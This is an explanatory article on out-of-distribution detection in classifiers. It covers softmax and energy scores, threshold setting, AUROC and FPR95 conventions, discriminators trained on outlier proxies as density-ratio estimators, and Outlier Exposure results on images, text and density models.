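# Training a classifier on stand-in outliers to detect out-of-distribution inputs

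## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a score and a threshold

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a model is in use, inputs that differ in kind from its training data. Most models are built on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. This assumption can fail in deployment. For example, users of a food classifier may upload selfies. An ordinary classifier will label each selfie as some dish, whereas a useful system would reject it or pass it to a person.

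The usual defence against unfamiliar inputs uses a formula to turn each input into one number, the score. The system then accepts or flags the input depending on which side of a cut-off, the threshold, the score falls. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) still pose the problem this way in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, ten years after the first simple baseline for it.

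### What counts as unfamiliar

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, bird, dog, frog and truck. Suppose a user gives a photograph of an apple to a neural network trained to classify these photographs. The apple photograph is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution than the one the training data represent. As in most benchmarks, it also shows none of the training classes. New photographs of the ten classes from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID).

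Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, give a stricter definition, under which a distribution over inputs and their labels is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has almost none. Real datasets only approximate this. CIFAR-100, a sister collection with a hundred other classes, is a standard source of OOD images for CIFAR-10, but it has a class of pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has a class of trucks. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes from another of their OOD sets.

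Inputs can differ from the training data through semantic shift or covariate shift. Semantic shift is a change in what the input shows, such as an apple given to a classifier with no apple class. Covariate shift is a change in style, quality or source while the classes stay the same, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent, so a pencil sketch of an apple would show both. OOD detection mostly targets semantic shift. Whether a detector should also flag covariate shift depends on the use. Flagging the blurred dog is a nuisance because the classifier should still recognise it, but flagging night scenes is useful if a system trained on daytime scenes may do badly on them. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted and restyled images of known classes as ID, every method they tested had trouble.

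Near OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues place CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both consist of photographs of objects, so the apple is a near case. The far group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and scenery. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, similarity in meaning doesn't clearly separate near from far, so the benchmark groups its OOD sets by how hard they are for existing detectors to identify. Higher results on far OOD there are partly a result of this grouping.

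Researchers in several neighbouring fields work on much the same problem. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) complain in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that these fields have developed separately, with little borrowing between them. The closest to out-of-distribution detection is open-set recognition, where a classifier must also label the known classes and detect the rest. Its benchmarks, however, usually split one dataset, for example with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown.

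### Why a classifier can be confident about an apple

The last layer of a classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ real numbers, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one over the ten known classes, leaving no share for "none of these". Training raises the probability of the correct class on ID images. On pictures of dogs, for example, it raises the dog logit above the other nine. This separates the known classes from one another but doesn't constrain the logits for apples. A round green shape may happen to raise the logit for frog. If that logit is 5 above the other nine, and those nine are equal, the softmax gives frog a probability of $e^5/(e^5 + 9) \approx 148/157$, or about 94%.

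Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the fast-growing exponential in the softmax function. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top class received an average probability of 91%. For printed letters, the average was 92%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, as an input moves away from the origin in almost any direction, a ReLU network's softmax probability for one class tends to 1. ReLU units pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Beyond some distance from the origin, the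 input's path stays inside a single region, where each logit changes at its own constant rate. The logit with the highest rate then exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit. The proof relies on the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in that region.

The theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and so limit how far an input can move from the training data. But it shows that confidence does not necessarily fade with distance from that data. Hein and colleagues add that dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, does not help in these cases. They also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on distances to the training points, avoid the problem by assigning nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from those points.

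### Two scores

Hendrycks and Gimpel nonetheless used the softmax output as their detector. A high probability on an unfamiliar input is misleading taken by itself, but the probability on familiar inputs tends to be higher still, and a detector needs only that difference. Their score is the maximum softmax probability:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_y \, p(y \mid x)$$

It needs no further training and no OOD data, and papers in the field still report it as the baseline.

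The second score keeps information that the softmax throws away. Take two images, one with a top logit of 10 and nine logits of 5, the other with a top logit of 5 and nine of 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get 94%. Yet the first image excited the whole output layer far more strongly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, measure that overall level with the energy:

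$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

The two images have energies of −10.06 and −5.06. Lower energy indicates an in-distribution input, so in practice the score is $-E(x)$, so that higher values mean "more familiar", as with softmax. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, with maximum softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

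The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy $E(x)$ plus the largest logit. On ID images, the largest logit tends to be high and the energy low, so the two partly cancel.

The classification loss alone does not fix the level of the energy for any image. Adding the same constant to all ten logits leaves the softmax, and therefore the loss, unchanged, but shifts the energy by the full constant. Liu and colleagues therefore claim too much for an ordinary classifier when they describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Experiments are needed to check whether apples usually end up with higher energy than dogs.

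### Setting the threshold

With either score, the detector accepts $x$ if $S(x)$ is at least $\lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Liu and colleagues choose $\lambda$ on ID data so that a high fraction passes, usually 95%. For example, if 1,000 ID photographs were held out of training, setting $\lambda$ between their fiftieth and fifty-first lowest scores lets 950 of them pass.

The method is attractive because the calculation uses no OOD inputs, but this also limits it. The procedure fixes the false-alarm rate on ID inputs at about 5% without determining how many OOD inputs get through. The 5% rate holds only while the ID inputs met in use resemble the held-out ones, and a run of blurred photographs may well raise it.

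Some scores are tuned on OOD data before a threshold is set. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, improved the softmax score by rescaling the logits and slightly altering each image, and they tuned both settings on 1,000 images held out from each OOD test set. In practice, nobody has such a sample of the outliers that will appear in use. Zhang and colleagues allow tuning only on outliers whose classes do not occur in the test, to avoid overoptimistic results.

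### AUROC and FPR95

One of the two main metrics in the literature is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random ID input gets a higher ID score than a random OOD input, so chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds and, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, stays the same whichever class counts as "positive".

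FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes a detector at a single threshold, and its meaning depends on which class is treated as positive. If ID is positive, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. If OOD is positive, it is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

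FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether ID or OOD images count as positive. Suppose a detector scores four fifths of OOD images below every ID image, while the remaining fifth have scores distributed exactly like those of ID images. Its AUROC is 90%. With ID as positive, the threshold accepts 95% of ID images and therefore 95% of the difficult fifth, so FPR95 is 19%. With OOD as positive, the threshold must flag 95% of OOD images, which includes three quarters of the difficult fifth. It then also flags three quarters of ID images, so FPR95 is 75%.

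Most later papers treat ID as positive, including those by Liang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). But *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which underlies much of the work on training with outliers, treats OOD as positive. The benchmark *OpenOOD* (2022) treated ID as positive, and its successor by Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, names OOD as the positive class but sets its threshold where 95% of the ID data pass.

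FPR95 figures from different papers are therefore not always comparable. For a CIFAR-10 classifier after Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 9.5%, and Liu and colleagues report 8.53% for their own run of the method. These figures are close, but they can't be compared because the first is a rate of false alarms, the second is a rate of missed outliers, and the two papers used different collections of test sets.

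Within one paper the comparison is sound. Liu and colleagues found that energy cut the average FPR95 of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On house numbers the two measures even disagreed, with FPR95 improving from 48.49% to 35.59% as AUROC slipped by about a point. The broader tests by Zhang and colleagues show a smaller advantage. Their AUROC figures, in per cent, include ImageNet-1K, with all thousand classes, and a subset of 200:

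| ID dataset | Near OOD, softmax | Near OOD, energy | Far OOD, softmax | Far OOD, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 91.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 75.9 | 85.2 | 89.5 |

The energy score does better than the other score on far OOD inputs in every row, most clearly on ImageNet-1K. On near OOD inputs, such as the apple, it does slightly worse in three of the four rows. On CIFAR-100, both scores unexpectedly do worse on the far group, which is supposed to be easier, than on the near group.

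### When outliers are rare

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common OOD inputs are, but AUROC and FPR95 do not. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 20% of OOD inputs. Its FPR95 is then 20%, with ID as the positive class.

Of the 9,900 ID inputs, 495 (5%) raise false alarms. The detector catches 80 of the 100 OOD inputs, so about 14% of its 575 alarms are correct.

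Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs. In that mixture, about 76% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only 1% of inputs were OOD, a detector that caught 80 outliers could raise at most 80 false alarms for at least half of its alarms to be correct. It would therefore have to accept about 99.2% of ID inputs instead of 95%.

Softmax and energy scores are used to separate ID from OOD inputs, but they come from a network that learned only to tell its own classes apart. The alternative is to train the network on outlier proxies, samples that stand in for the OOD inputs that may come later, so that it learns directly to separate ID inputs from others.

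## What a binary classifier trained on outliers estimates

Suppose a developer labels the CIFAR-10 photographs "in", labels a set of other images "out" to serve as outlier proxies, and trains a network to tell the two sets apart. This network, called a discriminator, outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is in-distribution (ID). With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, $D(x)$ approaches a known function of the two distributions, and many of the method's strengths and weaknesses follow from that function.

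### The optimal discriminator

Let $p(x \mid \text{in})$ be the probability density of ID inputs and $p(x \mid \text{out})$ that of the proxies, and let $p(\text{in})$ and $p(\text{out})$ be the shares of the two sets in the training data. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which charges the discriminator minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. On average over both sets it is

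$$L(D) = -p(\text{in})\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \text{in})}\big[\log D(x)\big] - p(\text{out})\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \text{out})}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big]$$

Each expectation is an integral weighted by a density, so the two terms combine into one:

$$L(D) = -\int \big[a(x) \log D(x) + b(x) \log(1 - D(x))\big]\, dx$$

Here $a(x) = p(x \mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})$ and $b(x) = p(x \mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})$.

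Now assume that $D$ can take any value at one input without affecting its value at any other. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets nearly the same problem as an exercise, under the same assumption. Its subject is generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a discriminator. Under this assumption, the loss is smallest when $D(x)$ is the best choice at each $x$ separately. Write $d$ for $D(x)$ at one fixed input. The contribution of that input is $-a \log d - b \log(1-d)$, and its derivative with respect to $d$ is

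$$-\frac{a}{d} + \frac{b}{1-d}$$

This is zero when $a(1-d) = bd$, which gives $d = a/(a+b)$. The second derivative, $a/d^2 + b/(1-d)^2$, is positive, so the point is a minimum. The optimal discriminator is therefore

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in})\,p(\text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})\,p(\text{out})} = p(\text{in} \mid x)$$

The last step, Bayes' rule, gives the probability that an input $x$ drawn from the pooled training data came from the ID set. Counting gives the same answer. If 30 ID photographs and 10 proxies fall into one small patch of the input space, the best single output for that patch is 30/40, or 75%.

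### Reading the output as a density ratio

Let $r(x) = p(x \mid \text{in}) / p(x \mid \text{out})$ be the density ratio, and let $c = p(\text{out})/p(\text{in})$. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $p(x \mid \text{out})\,p(\text{in})$ gives

$$D^*(x) = \frac{r(x)}{r(x) + c}$$

$D^*$ increases with $r$, since its derivative with respect to $r$, $c/(r+c)^2$, is positive. So ranking inputs by $D^*$ gives the same order as ranking them by $r$.

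The usual metrics depend only on the order in which a score ranks inputs. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke et al., 2022) proves that two scores have the same AUROC on every pair of ID and OOD distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same FPR95. The shares of the two sets affect $D^*$ only through $c$, which changes its values but not the ranking. The shares matter once a system needs a cut-off.

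The relation is simplest in terms of the discriminator's logit:

$$\log \frac{D^*(x)}{1 - D^*(x)} = \log r(x) - \log c$$

With equal shares, $\log c$ is zero and the logit is the log density ratio. The discriminator obtains this ratio without modelling either density, which is useful because the density of photographs is hard to model. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this "likelihood ratio trick" to flag individual pixels, with proxies in place of the unknown outliers. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) uses a different method to compute the log ratio between the ID data and an auxiliary reference in a single pass through a network, and uses the result directly as the OOD score.

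A result from 1933, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, explains why anyone would want this ratio. As *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) puts it for OOD detection, flagging inputs by their density ratio catches the largest possible share of outliers at every false-alarm rate. Suppose there are only four kinds of picture:

| Kind | Share of ID inputs | Share of outliers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 0.05 |
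| B | 3% | 30% | 0.1 |
| C | 20% | 25% | 0.8 |
| D | 75% | 5% | 15 |

A detector that may flag at most 5% of ID inputs catches the most outliers, 70%, by flagging A and B, the two kinds with the lowest ratios. Using any of that 5% on C or D instead would catch fewer outliers per false alarm.

The lemma applies only to outliers drawn from the density in the denominator, which for a discriminator is the density of the proxies. No score can beat $D^*$ if real outliers follow that same distribution, but $D^*$ can do worse than random guessing if they follow a different one.

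### An example in one dimension

Let each input be a single number. ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the proxies follow a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The two sets are of equal size. Then the normalising constants cancel, and so do the squares:

$$\log r(x) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(x-4)^2}{2} = 8 - 4x$$

The discriminator's decision boundary is at $x = 2$, halfway between the two means. It classifies smaller values of $x$ as ID and larger values as OOD, and separates ID inputs from the proxies with an AUROC of 99.8%.

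An outlier at $x = -4$ is as far from the centre of the ID data as the typical proxy, but on the other side. The log ratio there is 24, so the discriminator gives it a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-11}$ of being OOD. That is lower than the probability it gives any input near the centre of the training data, including $3 \times 10^{-4}$ at $x = 0$, the most typical ID input. If all real outliers came from a normal distribution with mean −4, the AUROC would be 0.2%, far below chance.

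The discriminator is correct about its training data. Among a million ID samples, about 32 lie below −4, while a million proxy samples would almost certainly include none, so any training input found at −4 came from the ID set. Both densities are tiny there, but the proxy density is far smaller, and their ratio does not reflect that both are small.

Spreading the proxies out changes the result. Let them be uniform between −10 and 10, with density 1/20 throughout. The ratio is then 20 times the ID density, and it equals 1 where

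$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-x^2/2} = \frac{1}{20}$$

The solutions are $x \approx \pm 2.04$. The discriminator now has two boundaries and flags outliers on both sides:

| Input | Probability of ID, proxies around 4 | Probability of ID, uniform proxies |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | over 99.99999999% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 99.97% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 52% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The discriminator trained with uniform proxies covers a wider range of outliers but raises a few more false alarms. It flags about 4.2% of ID inputs, against 2.3% for the first discriminator, because it cuts off both tails of the ID distribution. It also catches slightly fewer of the outliers around 4, 97.5% against 97.7%. The first discriminator is the better choice for someone who knows that all outliers will be large numbers, but people who deploy a model seldom have that kind of information.

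### Density estimation as discrimination from noise

In the uniform case the ratio was just the ID density times a constant. The same holds for images. If every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, uniform noise has density 1 everywhere, so $r(x) = p(x \mid \text{in})$ and

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + c}$$

A perfect estimate of the ID density and a perfect discriminator against uniform noise therefore rank all images identically. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive this as a special case of a more general lemma, that the ratio of any two densities ranks inputs like

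$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{in})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + c\, p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

for any positive $c$, provided that the second distribution covers the whole input space. (The main text of the paper misprints this denominator, and the proof in the appendix has it right.)

The equivalence may explain why generative models that estimate the density of their training images detect unfamiliar images rather poorly, even though such images ought to have a low density. These models sometimes assign higher densities to images from another dataset than to images from their own. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that the objective is at fault. Using the density amounts to measuring how well an image can be told from noise, and a discriminator trained to separate photographs of ten classes from noise needs to learn little about photographs of an eleventh, since those don't look like noise either.

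I think this explanation conflates the perfect discriminator, to which the equivalence applies, with one that somebody could train.

The perfect classifier $D^*$ gives apples and dogs different outputs, but the difference is too small to affect training. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose that, given the rest of the image, each number is confined to half its range. The density of a typical photograph is then $2^{3072}$, and $D^*$ falls short of 1 by about $10^{-925}$. For an apple with a density a trillion times lower, the shortfall is about $10^{-913}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish either shortfall from zero, so the loss doesn't push the network to separate apples from dogs.

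A generative model does not have this difficulty, because its training objective improves with every increase in the density it assigns to the training images. But even the exact density of the ID data can be a misleading score. For example, suppose the ID data has 3,072 independent coordinates, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, but practically every sample lies about 55 units away, because the small deviations in so many coordinates add up. An input at the origin would get the best score despite resembling no ID sample. Dividing the ID density by the density of a suitable proxy distribution, one with many samples near the origin, would correct this.

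Density also depends on how the data are encoded. Brightening the dark pixel values of every image stretches some parts of the input space and squeezes others, which changes the densities and can change their order. In a density ratio, the stretching factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same mathematics to argue that ranking by ID density might work in a better space, since it gives the best possible AUROC if the outliers are uniform in the space where the model measures density. That is correct, but it requires finding a space in which outliers nobody has seen yet are uniform.

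### Older versions of the idea

Statisticians turned problems without labels into classification problems well before deep learning. *Unsupervised Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, describes the device as a way to estimate an unknown density $g(x)$. The analyst draws artificial points from a known reference density $g_0(x)$, labels the real data 1 and the artificial data 0, and weights the points so that each set counts for half. A classifier trained on the pool estimates

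$$\mu(x) = \frac{g(x)}{g(x) + g_0(x)}$$

Since $g_0$ is known, solving for $g$ gives the density estimate $g_0(x)\,\mu(x)/(1 - \mu(x))$. In the chapter's illustration, a flexible form of logistic regression recovers the rough outline of the data from 200 data points in a plane and 200 uniform reference points.

In the chapter's account, the choice of reference distribution determines what counts as unusual. A classifier trained against uniform points detects departures from uniformity, and one trained against points from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data detects departures from normality. Shuffling each variable separately among the data points makes the variables independent in the reference sample, so the classifier detects associations between them. According to the chapter, the method had been "statistics folklore" for some time without much impact, perhaps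 because the artificial sample at least doubles the computation.

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, apply the idea to outliers and prove when it works. They define an anomaly as an input where the data are not concentrated, meaning that the density $h(x)$ of the data relative to a reference distribution is at most some level $\rho$. They then set up a classification problem in which a share $s = 1/(1+\rho)$ of the inputs comes from the data and the rest from the reference. The probability that an input belongs to the data is

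$$\frac{s\,h(x)}{s\,h(x) + 1 - s}$$

This exceeds one half exactly when $h(x) > (1-s)/s = \rho$. The best classifier therefore separates normal inputs from anomalies at the chosen level. The paper also shows that a classifier's error rate approaches the lowest possible one if and only if the region it marks as normal approaches the true region.

This result made it possible to compare anomaly detectors without labelled anomalies. The true region is unknown, so researchers can't directly measure how far an estimate is from it, but they can measure classification error on held-out data and fresh reference samples. Steinwart and colleagues compared detectors this way on 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised as 11,664 hourly records of 12 features, with a uniform reference. Their classifier, a support vector machine, did about as well as a mixture of normal distributions.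 Both did much better at nearly all levels than a single normal distribution and the one-class support vector machine, a standard method that uses no reference samples. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair to the one-class support vector machine because it was not designed around a reference distribution.

Generating artificial anomalies was already a well-known heuristic, and the paper is often useful today for the condition it places on that heuristic. The proof covers artificial anomalies sampled, in the right proportion, from the reference distribution that defines what counts as an anomaly. Anomalies generated in other ways may lead to bad results. The paper also points out that common density methods assume a uniform reference distribution without stating it. Bitterwolf and colleagues later made the same observation about images.

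### Why noise stops working in high dimension

Stand-in outliers drawn uniformly worked well on one-dimensional data and on 12 network features. On images, a discriminator learns very little from them because the space is too large for them to cover.

In the one-dimensional example, about 20% of the uniform proxies fell among the ID data, between −2.04 and 2.04, and these proxies determine where the boundary goes. With two independent coordinates, only 4% of the proxies fall within that range on both. With ten, about one in 8 million falls within it on all ten. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, no noise image will ever fall near the ID data.

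If the outliers are noise, many boundaries separate them from the ID photographs without error. One passes close around the ID photographs and would exclude photographs of apples. Another depends only on whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours, as they do in nearly all photographs but not in noise. Both give a loss close to zero. A network will probably find the second first because it is simpler, and training then has almost nothing left to correct.

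*Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) proves that when two distributions do not overlap, the optimal discriminator outputs 1 throughout the first and 0 throughout the second. The paper describes this as a problem for GAN training because a constant output gives the image generator no direction in which to improve. It is also a problem for OOD detection, because a score that is constant over large regions cannot rank the inputs within them. Uniform noise and photographs do overlap in principle, but no sample of realistic size will include an image from the overlap.

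Proxies are informative if they fall where ID inputs and plausible outliers are hard to tell apart. For example, training on ten thousand photographs of fruit, furniture and fish locates the boundary of CIFAR-10 better than training on any number of noise images.

### Where the argument stops

The derivation assumed that $D$ can take any value at any input and that the loss is averaged over the full distributions, but neither assumption holds for a real network. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) separates the optimal discriminator from the "empirical" one trained on a finite dataset. If no image appears in both training sets, a function that outputs 1 on every ID training image and 0 on every proxy has zero loss, whatever it outputs on other images. The architecture and training procedure, rather than the formula, then determine how the network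 treats a new image. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore call their equivalences asymptotic and warn that convergence to the optimum can be infinitely slow.

A model can also be too simple to represent the optimum. In one dimension with uniform proxies, the correct logit is about $2.08 - x^2/2$. A linear logit cannot decrease on both sides of zero, and because the data are symmetric, its best fit is constant. The classifier therefore outputs 50% for every input, however much data we train it on.

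The formula is a poor guide outside the range of the proxies. At $x = 12$, the uniform proxies have density zero and the normal ID density is about $2 \times 10^{-32}$, so the optimal discriminator classifies the input as ID with certainty. A trained model with a quadratic logit would extend the curve past 10 and classify the input as OOD, which is the sensible answer, though no training sample supports it. If the ID density were also zero at 12, the formula would give 0/0, and any output would be optimal because the output there would not affect the loss.

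Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend proxies whose distribution covers the entire input space, so that $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ has a definite value for any input. Uniform noise meets this requirement, but any sample a developer could draw would contain no points near the ID data. Photographs of other things cover the region near the ID data much better but leave most of the space uncovered, including many kinds of input that might turn up in use.

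## Outlier Exposure: training on real data from elsewhere

Photographs of other things are easy to obtain in large numbers. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used them as outlier proxies in a method they called Outlier Exposure (OE). They fine-tuned the classifier itself, rather than training a separate discriminator, to stay confident on ID images and to spread its probability evenly over all classes on the proxies. The score is the maximum softmax probability, as it is for an ordinary classifier.

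### The loss

The classifier keeps its usual loss on ID images and gains a second term for the proxies:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{proxies}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

The second term is the cross-entropy from the classifier's output to the uniform distribution over the $K$ classes. It reaches its minimum, $\log K$, when the classifier gives every class probability $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of this term relative to ordinary classification.

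For one proxy, the term equals $\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x')} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_i f_i(x')$, and its derivative with respect to the logit $f_k$ is $p(k \mid x') - 1/K$. If the proxy is the apple from the earlier example, with a frog logit 5 above the other nine, the term is 4.56, and its minimum is $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. The derivative is 0.84 for the frog logit and −0.09 for each of the others, so training lowers the frog logit and raises the rest until all ten are equal. With unlimited data, the best output is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution, with weights set by how likely the input is to be a proxy. OE is therefore closely related to the discriminator.

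In most of the image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained a convolutional network in the ordinary way, with 100 passes through the training data for CIFAR. They then fine-tuned it for 10 more passes with the combined loss and $\lambda = 0.5$. A pass ended when the ID images ran out, so fine-tuning often used only about 1% of the largest auxiliary set.

That set was 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, which supplied the proxies for the house-number and CIFAR classifiers. The proxies for classifiers of larger images came from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes. To keep the proxies separate from the test outliers, the researchers removed all CIFAR images from the first set and all ImageNet-1K images from the second, but the remaining images could still show the same subjects. The 80 million may well include other photographs of apples,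 as well as photographs of dogs, on which the loss would train a CIFAR-10 classifier to be unsure.

They also avoided tuning on the test outliers by choosing $\lambda$ using noise and damaged ID images, such as photographs cut into 16 patches and reassembled in the wrong order. They kept $\lambda$ small enough that classification accuracy hardly changed.

### Results on images

The results in the table are averages over ten runs and eight or nine sets of test outliers. All use the maximum softmax probability as the score. FPR95 treats OOD as the positive class, so it measures the rate of false alarms, where in-distribution inputs are flagged as OOD.

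| ID dataset | FPR95 before | FPR95 after OE | AUROC before | AUROC after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The improvement also held for outliers quite unlike the proxies. The house-number classifier's proxies were ordinary web photographs, yet its false-alarm rate when detecting icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%.

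These averages overstate how well the method worked on photographs. Three of the eight outlier sets for each CIFAR classifier consist of random noise or computer-generated blobs, which are easy to detect after OE. On the other five sets, OE lowers the average FPR95 from 40.3% to 14.9% for CIFAR-10 and from 70.0% to 53.3% for CIFAR-100.

The gains were smallest on near OOD inputs. The CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0% when tested on CIFAR-100 images, but the CIFAR-100 classifier's fell only from 64.9% to 62.1% when tested on CIFAR-10 images. The Places365 classifier did not improve on photographs of 69 kinds of scene missing from its training data, where its FPR95 was 87.3% before OE and 87.5% after. Its proxies came from ImageNet-22K, so it may have learned more about telling scenes from objects than about telling one kind of scene from another.

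Training with proxies from the start worked even better than fine-tuning, but took more time and sometimes more memory. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier misclassified 5.16% of ID test images. Fine-tuning with OE raised this to 5.27%, while training with OE from scratch lowered it to 4.26% and reduced FPR95 to 6.15%.

OE also brought the classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy when outliers were common. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on equal numbers of ID and OOD images, counting every prediction on an OOD image as wrong. On CIFAR-10, the typical gap fell from 19.4 percentage points without OE to 9.3 with it, even though both classifiers had already received a standard correction for overconfidence.

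### Text and density models

The same loss works on text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on three classification tasks and fine-tuned them for two passes with $\lambda = 1$, using sentences from Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) as proxies. They reported FPR90, the share of ID texts wrongly flagged when the detector catches 90% of outliers:

| Task | FPR90 before | FPR90 after OE |
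|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (posts by topic) | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (questions by type) | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews by sentiment) | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The nearly perfect result on TREC may be partly because TREC contains only questions, which are rare in Wikipedia, so a network could do well by learning to recognise a question. On SST, one of the outlier sets was IMDB, which also consists of film reviews, and OE lowered the false alarms from 83.1% to 32.6%. The subject and the possible sentiments were the same in both sets, so the detector was picking up a change of source. This sensitivity might be a nuisance in a sentiment classifier.

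Models that estimate a density have no class probabilities to flatten, so they need a different proxy term. PixelCNN++, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, assigns each image a negative log-likelihood, $\text{nll}(x)$, which should be higher for unfamiliar images. The variant of OE for this model compares an ID image with a proxy:

$$\max\{0,\; n + \text{nll}(x_{\text{in}}) - \text{nll}(x_{\text{out}})\}$$

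Here $n$ is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the proxy's negative log-likelihood exceeds the ID image's by at least one unit per pixel. Otherwise, training raises the proxy's negative log-likelihood relative to the ID image's.

Before this fine-tuning, the model usually gave house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 photographs, so its AUROC was only 15.8%. Two passes of OE raised it to 75.8%. With CIFAR-100 images as the outliers, AUROC rose from 52.4% to 68.5%. The CIFAR-10 classifier scored much higher after OE, with 98.4% on house numbers and 93.3% on CIFAR-100.

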